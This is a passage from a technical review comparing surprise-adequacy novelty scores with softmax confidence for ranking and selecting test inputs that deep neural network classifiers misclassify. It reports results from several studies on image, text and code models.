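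The choice of neurons may have affected the results. Both versions of the paper define DSA over all the neurons in the network, while Weiss and Tonella, who found a clear relationship between DSA and errors, used only one or a few layers. Early layers contain many activations that have little to do with the predicted class, and these could dominate a Euclidean distance. But the later version reports a much higher correlation with the same definition, so the choice of neurons can't be the whole explanation unless the code differed from the definition.

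Ma and colleagues wrote their own implementation of LSA and DSA for the preprint but used Kim and colleagues' published code for the later version. This change most likely explains the different correlations. Both versions include a 10-layer VGG network for CIFAR-10 with about 92% accuracy, and its DSA correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.266. The preprint's near-zero correlations are therefore poor evidence about surprise adequacy.

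### DeepGini and two faults in the comparison

Feng and colleagues reported the largest gap. On the MNIST test set with LeNet-5, ordering inputs by the team's Gini score gave a rescaled APFD of 0.984, while ordering by LSA or DSA gave 0.658. When they added about 40,000 adversarial images, Gini rose to 0.991 and the two surprise orderings fell to 0.503 and 0.490, no better than chance. Two features of the experiment disadvantaged the surprise orderings.

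Feng and colleagues chose tests by surprise coverage, with 1,000 buckets, rather than ranking them by surprise score. They added each new test because it filled an empty bucket. An input with a DSA of 0.1 could be placed as early as one with a DSA of 1.9 if its bucket was still empty, so the method ignores how much more surprising the second input is.

The method also soon runs out of empty buckets. For DSA, 531 of the 10,000 test images were enough to reach maximum coverage, and for LSA, 220 were enough. The remaining images, about 95% of the test set for DSA and 98% for LSA, add nothing to coverage, so the method has no basis for ordering them.

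Even the 0.658 may have little to do with surprise. Several neuron-coverage criteria in the same table reach their maximum after only three to five tests and can't rank the remaining images, yet they all score about 0.638. Random ordering of the remaining images should have given a score close to 0.5, so those images were probably in some fixed order that happened to put errors early.

Weiss and Tonella later reported roughly 65% for DSA's coverage ordering on MNIST, in line with Feng and colleagues. Ranking by raw DSA gave 92.48%, so most of DSA's apparent weakness on ordinary MNIST digits came from the coverage step. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the coverage orderings only mildly inferior to the raw scores, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 27 points.

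The other fault is the use of adversarial images. Attacks change the same output used to compute confidence scores. An attack that stops as soon as the prediction flips might change a digit's softmax values from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.49, 0.50, 0.01). The attack causes the misclassification and also lowers the top probability to 0.50, so any confidence score will rank the image among those most likely to be misclassified.

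Ma and colleagues saved thousands of intermediate images while two attacks were running and found that the network's uncertainty rose steadily as each attack approached a misclassification. When they added 10,000 images from the FGSM attack to the CIFAR-10 test set, maximum probability had a correlation of 0.704 with errors on the VGG network, where the highest possible value without ties is about 0.705. DSA's correlation was 0.498, well above its 0.266 on real images, because attacks also leave unusual activation traces. Ma and colleagues concluded that researchers should be cautious about using adversarial data to evaluate test selection.

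### A hundred training runs on four datasets

Weiss and Tonella designed their study to avoid both faults. They ranked inputs by raw surprise as well as by coverage, and replaced the adversarial images with corrupted inputs, which do not depend on the network. The image corruptions included noise, blur and changes in brightness. The text corruptions imitated typing errors, bad autocorrection and word-by-word translation.

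They used three image datasets and IMDB, a set of film reviews that the network classifies as positive or negative. They trained 100 networks for each dataset and compared 39 methods: Gini, four other uncertainty scores, ten methods based on surprise and 24 based on neuron coverage. Each corrupted test set also contained the ordinary test inputs. These are the average raw APFD values for the main scores:

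| Test set | DSA | MDSA, per class | LSA, per class | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.48% | 89.86% | 87.47% | 98.22% |
| MNIST, with corrupted images | 69.73% | 68.64% | 65.13% | 88.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.71% | 64.34% | 60.99% | 86.42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with corrupted images | 71.48% | 64.29% | 64.26% | 72.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.17% | 56.13% | 49.77% | 70.81% |
| CIFAR-10, with corrupted images | 57.93% | 52.98% | 47.28% | 68.79% |
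| IMDB | 66.20% | 65.78% | 55.83% | 73.52% |
| IMDB, with corrupted text | 65.18% | 64.14% | 56.14% | 68.93% |

Maximum probability came first in every row, and DSA was always the best of the surprise scores. Weiss and Tonella compared the methods in pairs and corrected for 741 comparisons. The softmax scores beat the best surprise scores with very low p-values and large effects, but did not differ significantly from one another. They gave identical results on IMDB, which has two classes, because each is a function of the same probability and ranks the inputs in the same order.

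Raw APFD understates some of these gaps. The CIFAR-10 networks were 69% accurate, so a perfect ordering would have scored only about 85%. Converting APFD to AUROC with the reported accuracies gives about 0.66 for DSA and 0.80 for maximum probability on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and 0.93 and 0.99 respectively on MNIST. LSA did no better than random selection on CIFAR-10.

DSA seems to predict misclassification much better on more accurate networks. The two CIFAR-10 networks in the later study by Ma and colleagues had an accuracy of 91% to 92%, and DSA had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.89 on them. A network that misclassifies almost a third of its images probably has classes that overlap heavily in activation space, so many of its errors lie among familiar traces. But the architectures and layers also differed, so accuracy may not be the only reason.

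Dropout was less consistent than either DSA or the softmax scores. It was the best method on the corrupted versions of MNIST (90.59%) and Fashion-MNIST (73.07%), but on IMDB it scored 60.38%, below DSA. So not every uncertainty score consistently beats surprise scores.

The softmax scores were also much faster. On MNIST, per-class LSA (152 seconds) and dropout (221 seconds) took longer than MDSA and less time than DSA. But even DSA's 17 minutes is short compared with the time needed to label thousands of images, so its running time would hardly matter if it found more errors.

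### When corruption helps novelty

When the test set contained unfamiliar inputs, novelty scores nearly caught up on Fashion-MNIST, where the gap shrank from almost 10 points to less than 1. They fell further behind on MNIST, where the gap grew from 6 points to 18.

This may be because the networks misclassified about 46% of the corrupted clothing images but only about 12% of the corrupted digits. We can calculate these rates from the reported accuracies because half of each corrupted test set consisted of ordinary inputs. Only 10% of the ordinary clothing images were misclassified, so a score that merely separates corrupted clothing images from ordinary ones will find many errors. For digits, DSA probably gave high scores to many strange-looking images that the network still classified correctly, ranking them above real errors.

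This problem affects confidence less, because a corrupted digit that the network recognises easily will usually keep its high softmax probability. But confidence still got worse at predicting errors under corruption. On Fashion-MNIST, its AUROC fell from about 0.90 to 0.81 while DSA's stayed at about 0.80, so the two nearly tied.

A novelty score is most useful for finding errors when the model fails on a large share of unfamiliar inputs. A tester can't be sure of that share in advance, but a small labelled sample from the new source would give a rough estimate.

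### Choosing inputs for retraining

Testers can also use these scores to choose which inputs to label and add to the training set to improve the model. An input that the network gets wrong is not always a useful training example. Weiss and Tonella argue that the best inputs to add are those that the training data represent poorly, which should favour novelty scores.

Their results were much closer than for finding errors. They split each test set in two, used each method to pick inputs from one half, retrained the network with them and measured its accuracy on the other half. Here are the gains over picking the same number of inputs at random, in percentage points, for the test sets with corrupted inputs:

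| Dataset | DSA | MDSA, per class | Gini | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.41 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| IMDB | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

DSA did not differ significantly from the uncertainty scores. This is only weak evidence that they are equally good, because the choice of method made little difference overall. On the ordinary test sets, no method in the main results beat random selection by more than 0.3 points.

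Other retraining experiments broadly agree with this. In the later study by Ma and colleagues, networks started with 10,000 training images and received 5,000 more in each round. Accuracy rose faster when the new images were chosen by surprise or uncertainty than by neuron coverage, and the differences between surprise and uncertainty were small. In the preprint, LSA and DSA did worse than the uncertainty scores, which is another sign that something was wrong with the earlier implementation.

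Byun and colleagues found that DSA was slightly better than softmax entropy for choosing extra training data. They added 600 test digits to the training set of each of four networks, and all four were more accurate when they chose the digits by last-layer DSA. The largest difference was on network D, which reached 91.87% with DSA and 89.93% with entropy. Random selection gave 90.57% on that network, which was also better than entropy. But they retrained each network only once per method, and they describe the result as preliminary.

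Feng and colleagues, by contrast, reported a large advantage for Gini. After retraining with the first 10% of the adversarial images in each ordering, average accuracy on other adversarial images was 0.96 for Gini, 0.84 for LSA coverage and 0.85 for DSA coverage. Both faults from their ranking experiment apply here too. They also had no random baseline, so we can't tell whether ordering by LSA or DSA coverage helped at all. Neuron coverage gave about the same accuracy (0.83 to 0.85), which suggests that none of the coverage methods did much to select useful images.

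### Later work on prioritization

Weiss and Tonella replicated the advantage of confidence over surprise coverage, using different network designs and code they wrote without consulting the DeepGini study's code. They also confirmed that DSA usually beats LSA and that MDSA is faster than LSA, with similar or better results. Byun and colleagues found that DSA and entropy were nearly tied at ranking errors, but nobody seems to have replicated that result.

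Researchers still include surprise scores in new comparisons. For example, Li and colleagues compared their 2026 method with 23 baselines, including several surprise scores.

Newer methods tend to improve on confidence scores while still using them. *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* (2023) combines a model's uncertainty about an input with its uncertainty about neighbouring inputs. This makes the selected tests more varied, and it improved on the simple uncertainty scores in experiments on five datasets.

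Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, argue against ranking inputs by confidence because networks can be confidently wrong. Such a ranking leaves those errors until late and uses labels on inputs that the network got right with low confidence. Their method keeps copies of the network from up to 30 points during training and measures how much each copy's softmax output for an input differs from the final network's. An input whose predictions keep changing gets a high priority, even if the final network is confident about it.

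However, Liu and colleagues' final score adds this instability to the softmax margin of the finished network, with both on the same scale. They report gains of 1.5% to 16.6% over competing methods on a measure of how early a ranking finds errors. Other information can evidently reveal some errors that confidence misses. But instability during training differs from distance to the training traces, so this result provides little evidence about surprise adequacy.

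### What a lower score can mean

Despite these results, novelty could still add information to confidence, because a weaker score can find errors that a stronger one misses. The gap between their AUROCs also depends on which errors the test set contains. Suppose that 90% of a model's errors are on ambiguous inputs and 10% are on unfamiliar inputs that the model classifies with high confidence. A score that ranks every ambiguous error above all the correct predictions, but is no better than chance on the unfamiliar ones, has an AUROC of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A score that ranks every unfamiliar error above all the correct predictions, but is no better than chance on the ambiguous ones, has an AUROC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

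The second score's AUROC is 40 points lower, but if the mix of errors were reversed, the two AUROCs would swap even though each score still measured the same thing. A very noisy copy of the first score could also have an AUROC of 0.55 while adding no new information, so AUROC alone isn't enough to distinguish such a copy from the second score.

The same caution applies to ties. Entropy and DSA both scored about 88 on network D in the study by Byun and colleagues, which could mean that they ranked the digits in nearly the same order or that they found different errors at about the same rate. The tables in these studies give a total for each score but not how many errors two scores both find. The tables are good evidence that a tester who can use only one score on a standard classification test set should choose softmax confidence.

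## Whether novelty adds information once confidence is known

To check whether novelty helps predict errors once confidence is known, researchers can compare inputs with the same confidence, add novelty to a regression that already includes confidence, or combine the two scores and test the result on held-out data.

### Inputs with the same confidence

In an invented example, models A and B each classify 2,000 inputs, half with high confidence and half with low. Novel inputs are more common in the low-confidence half.

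| Confidence | Novelty | Inputs | Errors, model A | Errors, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 800 | 16 (2%) | 8 (1%) |
| High | High | 200 | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) |
| Low | Low | 200 | 60 (30%) | 44 (22%) |
| Low | High | 800 | 240 (30%) | 256 (32%) |

Novelty predicts errors overall for both models. Model A gets 24.4% of novel inputs and 7.6% of familiar inputs wrong. For model B, the rates are 26.8% and 5.2%. But within each confidence band, model A's error rate is the same for novel and familiar inputs. Its novelty score predicts errors only because novel inputs tend to have low confidence. For model B, novelty also predicts errors within each band.

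Suppose a tester has labelled all 1,000 low-confidence inputs and can label 200 more. If the tester chooses novel inputs, they will find 4 more errors in model A, the same as the average for random choice, and 12 more in model B.

Among model B's confident predictions, those on novel inputs are six times as likely to be wrong as those on familiar ones. Yet ranking inputs by confidence band alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, and adding novelty raises it only to 0.78. A small gain in AUROC can therefore still matter to a tester looking for confident errors.

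The bands also have to be narrow. In a band from 0.5 to 0.9, the more novel inputs may be the less confident ones, and novelty would then seem to add information that a finer measure of confidence already contains.

*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies this design to 504 public models. Proximity is high for inputs close to other data, so it is roughly the opposite of novelty. A model has no proximity bias if, at every confidence level, its accuracy is the same whatever the proximity. The bias appeared in a wide range of architectures. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one constant, left the bias almost unchanged, which makes sense because the correction does not depend on where an input lies.

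*Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) reports that predictions on atypical inputs are both less accurate and more overconfident. Lower accuracy alone would not show that atypicality adds information, because the model's confidence might fall by the same amount. Greater overconfidence is better evidence, because it means that accuracy falls further than confidence does. Taking atypicality into account improved uncertainty estimates and, in a case study, improved a skin-lesion classifier's performance across groups with different skin tones.

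### Adding distance to a regression

A regression can use exact confidence values instead of bands:

log-odds of an error = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × novelty

Adding the novelty term never makes the fit to the training data worse, so the comparison with a confidence-only model has to use held-out inputs. A positive b₂ also isn't enough to show that novelty adds information. If the true relationship between confidence and errors is curved, novelty can get a positive weight just by making up for the poor fit of a straight line.

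Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, ran this test on a ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The novelty score was the distance from an input's trace to the average trace of its predicted class, after rescaling each neuron by its spread. Gogulapati fitted the regressions on 1,000 images and tested them on 10,000 others, of which the network misclassified 708. The last three columns count the errors among the predictions that each score rated as most trustworthy:

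| Score | AUROC for errors | Top 5,000 | Top 8,000 | Top 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.923 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 98 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| Maximum probability and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 99 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

Adding distance made the ranking worse and reduced the number of predictions that a user could safely accept. With 1,000 labelled images for choosing a threshold, a user could accept 84.8% of the test images using entropy and 80.6% using the three-part score, with a statistical guarantee of at most 5% errors in both cases. With only 250 labelled images, the user could still accept 70.8% using entropy, but no threshold on the three-part score gave that guarantee.

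The evidence is limited to one network, which one researcher trained once on one dataset and tested only on clean images with a very simple distance measure. Resampling the test images gave a range of 0.035 to 0.049 for the drop in AUROC from adding distance, so the choice of test images does not explain the drop, but another training run might give a different result.

### Noise or a poor way of combining

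The rank correlation between distance and confidence was about 0.39, so confidence accounts for about 15% of the variation in the distance ranks (0.39 squared). The other 85% could have contained new information about errors, but the combined score did not improve. Gogulapati therefore suggests that this part of the distance may be mostly noise for finding errors.

But noise alone can't explain why the ranking got worse, because a regression can give a useless signal a weight of zero, and this one gave distance a clearly positive weight. Gogulapati's other explanation is that logistic regression optimises predicted probabilities, not the ranking, and that most maximum probabilities are clustered just below 1.

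The published coefficients support this explanation. Suppose two predictions have maximum probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999, and one other class gets the rest. If these probabilities are accurate, the first prediction is ten times as likely to be wrong. In the fitted model, the difference in confidence changes the log-odds of an error by only about 0.06, as much as a tenth of a standard deviation in distance does. The combined score therefore ranks confident predictions mostly by distance, and it lets through the most extra errors among those predictions. Using the logarithm of one minus the maximum probability would have preserved the tenfold difference.

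The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, avoids most of this problem. It was 0.0533 without distance and 0.0535 with it, so distance did not help by this measure either. But the Brier score is not very sensitive to rare errors. In the invented example, adding novelty improves it only from 0.115 to 0.114 for model B. So the experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from this distance on clean images, but it could easily have missed a small one.

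*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) reports a far larger gain on the same dataset. A detector trained on activation statistics from five layers had an average AUROC of 79.0% for detecting errors, compared with 50.5% for maximum probability. But 50.5% is close to chance, and Gogulapati measured 92.3% for maximum probability on a network with similar accuracy, so the baseline was probably faulty. The detector was also erratic, with AUROCs of 50.0%, 90.9% and 96.2% in three training runs.

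### DuFP and the source of its gains

DuFP, the test-ordering method that Li and colleagues introduced in their 2026 paper on ambiguity and atypicality, seems to contradict Gogulapati's result. It scales each trace in the last hidden layer to length 1 and measures r_c, the distance to its k-th nearest training trace in class c. A short distance means that the class is dense around the input. If all classes are the same size and the layer has d neurons, the two parts of the score are

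log ambiguity = d × log(r_predicted / r_rival)

log atypicality = d × log(r_predicted) + a constant

where the rival is the most probable other class. DuFP rescales both to run from 0 to 1 over the test set and combines them:

score = (1 − λ) × ambiguity + λ × atypicality

Li and colleagues tested it on six datasets, including two of text, against 22 other ways of ordering the inputs. It had the highest APFD in 14 of 18 settings and the second highest in the other four. Each cell gives the APFD for maximum probability and then for DuFP:

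| Dataset | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7%, 87.5% | 54.8%, 55.9% | 51.6%, 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1%, 78.8% | 70.0%, 72.5% | 49.6%, 55.6% |
| SVHN | 88.7%, 90.9% | 87.8%, 90.0% | 50.3%, 65.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.9%, 87.4% | 86.1%, 86.6% | 84.4%, 85.1% |
| AGNews | 85.1%, 86.3% | 73.2%, 74.8% | 75.8%, 76.5% |
| DBPedia | 90.7%, 95.6% | 80.7%, 81.8% | 82.7%, 84.7% |

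On clean CIFAR-10, the difference amounts to an AUROC of about 0.86 for DuFP and 0.84 for maximum probability.

DuFP uses the softmax output only to find the predicted class, and its ambiguity score also comes from the activations, so these gains don't measure what novelty adds to confidence. The ratio in the ambiguity score is almost the same as the one in the version of DSA that measures both distances from the input, but it uses the k-th nearest neighbour instead of the nearest. Part of the improvement may therefore come from measuring competition between classes more accurately than the softmax does.

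In the ablation, APFD rose and then fell as Li and colleagues increased λ, the weight on atypicality, from 0. Adding some atypicality therefore improved on ambiguity alone, but atypicality alone was not the best choice. They chose a default λ of 0.2 using labelled images held out from the training data. The same procedure gave 0.01 for ImageNet-100, which has many classes and few examples of each, so nearly all of DuFP's half-point gain on clean ImageNet-100 images probably comes from its ambiguity score.

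Adding the atypicality score to the softmax margin would have tested the question more directly. Both parts of DuFP also use the same neighbour distances, which may be a weakness. Yang and colleagues warn that two scores taken from the same full trace can get worse together when distances in that space become unreliable.

DuFP's large lead over the surprise scores is not informative, because Li and colleagues ordered inputs by surprise coverage, as Feng and colleagues had done, and did not test a ranking by raw DSA. With the coverage ordering, per-class DSA scored 50.3% on clean CIFAR-10, which is no better than chance.

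### Rejecting errors and foreign inputs together

Novelty has a clearer role when a system also receives inputs that belong to none of its classes. Every prediction on such an input is wrong, so the system should reject these inputs along with its ordinary errors. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, developed a method for this task called SIRC. It starts with a confidence score and increases the uncertainty of unusual inputs:

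uncertainty = (1 − p₁) × (1 + exp(−b(s − a)))

Here p₁ is the maximum probability and s is a second score that is low for unfamiliar inputs. The constant a is three standard deviations below the average of s on familiar data, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. For an input with average s, the last factor is 1.05, so the uncertainty depends almost entirely on confidence. When s is six standard deviations below average, the factor is 21. A prediction with 99% confidence then gets an uncertainty of 0.21, the same as an average input with 80% confidence.

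They trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them with nine sources of foreign images. The second score was either the total activation in the last hidden layer or the residual, which is the part of the trace outside the directions where familiar traces vary most. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of input from correct predictions, averaged over five training runs of a ResNet-50:

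| Score | Errors on familiar images | Foreign images, average | Random noise | Similar ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 90.4% | 91.0% | 89.3% | 85.6% |
| Total activation | 48.1% | 78.2% | 97.4% | 52.3% |
| Residual | 47.6% | 58.5% | 91.3% | 44.3% |
| SIRC, maximum probability and residual | over 90.2% | 92.6% | 98.2% | 85.5% |

Neither activation score predicted errors on familiar images better than chance, but adding the residual to confidence improved detection of foreign images. Nearly all of the benefit came from images that looked very different from the training data, and there was no benefit for images from similar classes.

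Other detectors often did worse than maximum probability at this joint task, even when they were better at separating familiar from foreign images. Xia and Bouganis point out that a detector can improve this separation by treating misclassified familiar images as more trustworthy. Energy, for example, had an AUROC of 92.1% for detecting foreign images, slightly higher than that of maximum probability, but only 82.1% for detecting misclassified familiar images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) similarly criticizes evaluations for still mostly treating the two kinds of failure separately.

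The best score also depends on the mix of ordinary errors and foreign images. Plain maximum probability was best when ordinary errors made up most of the total penalty, and SIRC overtook it as foreign images became more common or more heavily penalized.

### What the best rule would use

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best possible rule for this task. Let m(x) be the true probability of the most likely class if input x is familiar, and let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of familiar and foreign inputs. With a cost c_in for rejecting familiar inputs and c_out for accepting foreign ones, minimising the total cost means rejecting x when

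(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − m(x)) + c_out × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in

A confidence score is meant to estimate the first term. Novelty matters for the second, because a score such as LSA estimates p_in. If foreign inputs are absent or carry no penalty, c_out is zero and only the first term remains.

Novelty can therefore add information in two ways. It can help detect foreign inputs, or it can correct the softmax's errors in estimating m(x). The evidence on overconfidence suggests that the softmax does make such errors. On a standard test set, novelty can add information only by correcting them.

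*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) arrives at the same two quantities and describes SIRC as suboptimal. One difference is that SIRC multiplies 1 − p₁ by a factor, whereas the best rule adds the two terms and so can reject an input however confident the network is. Under SIRC, if a network gives its top class a probability of 0.999999 on a strange image, a factor of 21 still leaves an uncertainty of only about 0.00002.

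Franc and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can be guaranteed to learn a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone. Their method needs a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs as well as familiar data, but the mixture can be unlabelled. Testers often already have such a mixture in their unlabelled field data.

### Novelty relative to the predicted class

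Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, give the most careful test of what a novelty score contributes after it has been combined with confidence. Their method, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which training traces vary most and measures the distance to the 100th nearest training trace of the predicted class. It then converts confidence and distance to percentiles among correctly classified validation images and adds their logarithms, with a weight w on confidence:

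score = w × log(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) × log(typicality percentile)

This largely avoids the crowding problem in Gogulapati's regression. Moving an input from average typicality to the least typical 1% has the same effect as lowering its confidence percentile by about 19% when w = 0.95, and by about 81% when w = 0.70.

Shin and Kim chose w on ordinary ImageNet images and then tested the score on 77 sets of altered or unusual images from the same classes. These are the average AUROCs for errors on three of their networks:

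| Network | Maximum probability | SIRC with residual | CANARY | Weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.70 |

CANARY's improvements over maximum probability are small but very consistent. Across five networks, it equalled or beat maximum probability in 379 of 385 comparisons, and its largest shortfall was 0.0002. SIRC did so in only 215, and its largest shortfall was 0.039.

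Their analysis also helps explain why novelty scores can predict errors but add so little to confidence. Used alone, distance from the predicted class had an AUROC 5.6 points higher than distance from the whole training set. When each distance was combined with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. Distance from the predicted class seems to predict errors largely because it reflects how well the classes are separated, which the softmax already measures.

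Shin and Kim conclude that a score can avoid being redundant with confidence only by leaving out the high-variance directions, but their results don't support such a strong claim. The AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.002 as they varied the share of these directions removed from 0 to 90%. An ordinary nearest-neighbour distance to the predicted class, much like the numerator of DSA, would apparently have worked nearly as well.

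The benefit was larger for networks with less reliable confidence. On ordinary images, maximum probability had AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865 for two versions of ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning. On the altered images, CANARY improved the first version by 0.08 points and the second by 0.42. Novelty may be compensating for faults in a particular network's softmax. If so, better training or a better confidence score might bring some of the same benefit.

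### How the benefit depends on the input

These studies disagree much less when we consider each kind of input separately. Clean images from the training distribution include no foreign inputs for novelty scores to detect, so the scores can help only by correcting the softmax. The study of 504 models suggests that the softmax has errors to correct, but Gogulapati's simple distance did not correct them. DuFP did improve on confidence for these images, but its results don't show how much of the improvement was due to novelty.

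Novelty can add slightly more information for unusual images from known classes. On a ResNet-50, CANARY raised the AUROC by 0.0003 for images with added noise and by 0.006 for drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Even where confidence performed poorly, the gain was small. On photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, maximum probability had an AUROC of only 0.554, and CANARY raised it to 0.556. Results also varied in Weiss and Tonella's comparison, where DSA nearly caught up with confidence on corrupted clothing images but fell further behind on corrupted digits.

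The case for using novelty as well as confidence is strongest for inputs that look very different from the training data. SIRC's result for noise agrees with the gains Kamoi and Kobayashi got by combining Mahalanobis distance with ODIN.

Adversarial attacks that stop as soon as the prediction flips tend to leave the network with low confidence, but some of the attacks that Li and colleagues used, such as BIM and PGD, can keep changing the image and make the network confident in the wrong class. On their three sets of small adversarial images, maximum probability did no better than about 50% to 52%, and DuFP scored about 6 to 16 points higher. On ImageNet-100, where confidence still worked well, DuFP scored less than one point higher. Even the large gains may not require a measure of distance from the training data, since a simple neuron-coverage ordering scored 69.4% on the adversarial house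 numbers, compared with 65.8% for DuFP.

Combining the scores cannot detect an error when the network is confident and the trace looks typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim acknowledge this blind spot in CANARY and suggest adding signals such as the distance to the decision boundary or features of the raw image. The boundary distance is unlikely to help much if it is measured in the last hidden layer, because there it is closely tied to the softmax margin.

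## Evidence from other tasks, language models and industrial use

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Researchers have also tested surprise scores on source code, film reviews, Android apps and driving. Some of these tasks use networks without a softmax output, so researchers have to compare novelty scores with other measures of uncertainty.

### Language models that classify code

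Asgari and colleagues used 17 language models that others had fine-tuned, each for one of three tasks. Three models were for clone detection (classifying whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing), five for detecting security vulnerabilities in C code, and nine for detecting technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). The 17 models' accuracy ranged from 42% to 99%.

The study combined seven scores with 12 ways of choosing which inputs to label, and added simple random sampling as a baseline. None of the 12 just takes the highest-scoring inputs. One of the two best at finding errors, RHC-Sampling, splits the test set at random into as many groups as there are inputs to label. It then draws one input from each group, with a probability proportional to the score. The table shows the errors it found among 200 labelled inputs:

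| Score | Clone detection | Vulnerabilities | Technical debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, no score | 40.6 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| Maximum probability | 83.4 | 92.1 | 101.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.9 | 101.8 |
| Entropy | 91.9 | 94.5 | 83.6 |
| Gini | 84.5 | 92.4 | 102.4 |
| DSA | 96.8 | 68.5 | 119.0 |
| LSA | 70.8 | 78.5 | 105.6 |
| MDSA | 84.5 | 72.2 | 108.5 |

The vulnerability results are similar to the image results but worse for the surprise scores, with DSA and MDSA finding fewer errors than random sampling. On technical debt, however, all three surprise scores beat all four confidence scores.

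DSA's small lead on clone detection is misleading. Asgari and colleagues label the figures as medians with interquartile ranges, but the random-sampling row matches the mean and standard deviation of the models' error rates, so the other rows are probably means and standard deviations too. If so, the standard deviation over the three clone models is 78 for DSA and 8 for the margin. DSA must then have found about 50 errors or fewer on at least one model, while the margin found more than 80 on each.

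The sampling method may explain part of this. Sampling inputs in proportion to a score depends on the relative sizes of the scores as well as their order. If 1 − p₁ is 0.001 for an easy input and 0.4 for a hard one, the hard input is 400 times as likely to be drawn. If the same two inputs have DSA values of 0.5 and 1.0, the hard input is only twice as likely to be drawn. Sampling by DSA could therefore find few errors on a model that is 99% accurate, even if DSA ranks the inputs well.

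The technical-debt result may be partly due to a weak baseline. Seven of the nine models can assign several labels to the same code, and each label has its own probability, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. The maximum probability therefore reflects only the most likely label, and the model may be wrong about another one. A confidence score that covered every label would be a fairer baseline.

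Across all tasks and budgets, margin and maximum probability ranked highest for finding errors, with DSA close behind and LSA and MDSA lower. The surprise scores' running time mattered much less than for small image classifiers, since running the language models took a median of 142 seconds per 1,000 inputs and computing the scores added about 3 seconds. These results cover only classification. Asgari and colleagues left out code generation, where the output is a sequence and these scores have no direct equivalent.

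### Estimating accuracy

Testers may also want to estimate a model's accuracy without labelling the whole test set. A sample with a disproportionate number of errors overstates the error rate unless the tester corrects for how it was chosen. Suppose a model gets 5% of 900 familiar inputs wrong and 50% of 100 unfamiliar ones, for an overall error rate of 9.5%. Labelling 40 from each group would find about 22 errors, or 27.5% of the sample. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the test set gives 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%.

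Asgari and colleagues made such corrections. The table gives the typical error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for two methods that group inputs by score and sample at random within each group. The k-centre method spreads its groups across the whole range of scores.

| Task | Random sampling | Ordinary groups, maximum probability | Ordinary groups, DSA | k-centre, maximum probability | k-centre, DSA |
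|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 2.5 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Vulnerabilities | 3.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Technical debt | 3.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

With ordinary groups, DSA was clearly better than maximum probability, which did worse than using no score. With k-centre groups, most of the difference disappeared, except on technical debt. Asgari and colleagues suggest that surprise captures unusual code structure that confidence misses. But if that were the main reason for DSA's advantage, changing the grouping method should not have helped maximum probability so much.

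LSA and MDSA ranked highest for this goal across all settings. According to Asgari and colleagues, *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) had found a similar split on images, where DSA was best for estimating accuracy and confidence was best for exposing errors.

### Three goals and five kinds of shift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, reached a very different conclusion about finding errors. They compared 15 selection methods on handwritten digits, film reviews, Android malware and steering angles. Besides ordinary test sets, they used sets in which half the inputs were corrupted, adversarial, newer than the training data, from another source, or drawn with a different mix of labels. They chose between 50 and 200 inputs at a time, 125 on average. These are the averages over the 22 classification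 settings:

| Measure | Gini | Entropy | DSA | Best of the 15 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 59.1 | 58.6 | 105.1 | DSA, 105.1 |
| Clusters of similar errors found | 6.9 | 7.1 | 10.2 | DSA, 10.2 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, points | 35.9 | 35.5 | 73.1 | Random sampling, 2.0 |
| Accuracy gained by retraining, points | 3.6 | 3.7 | −0.3 | A neuron-coverage method, 4.4 |

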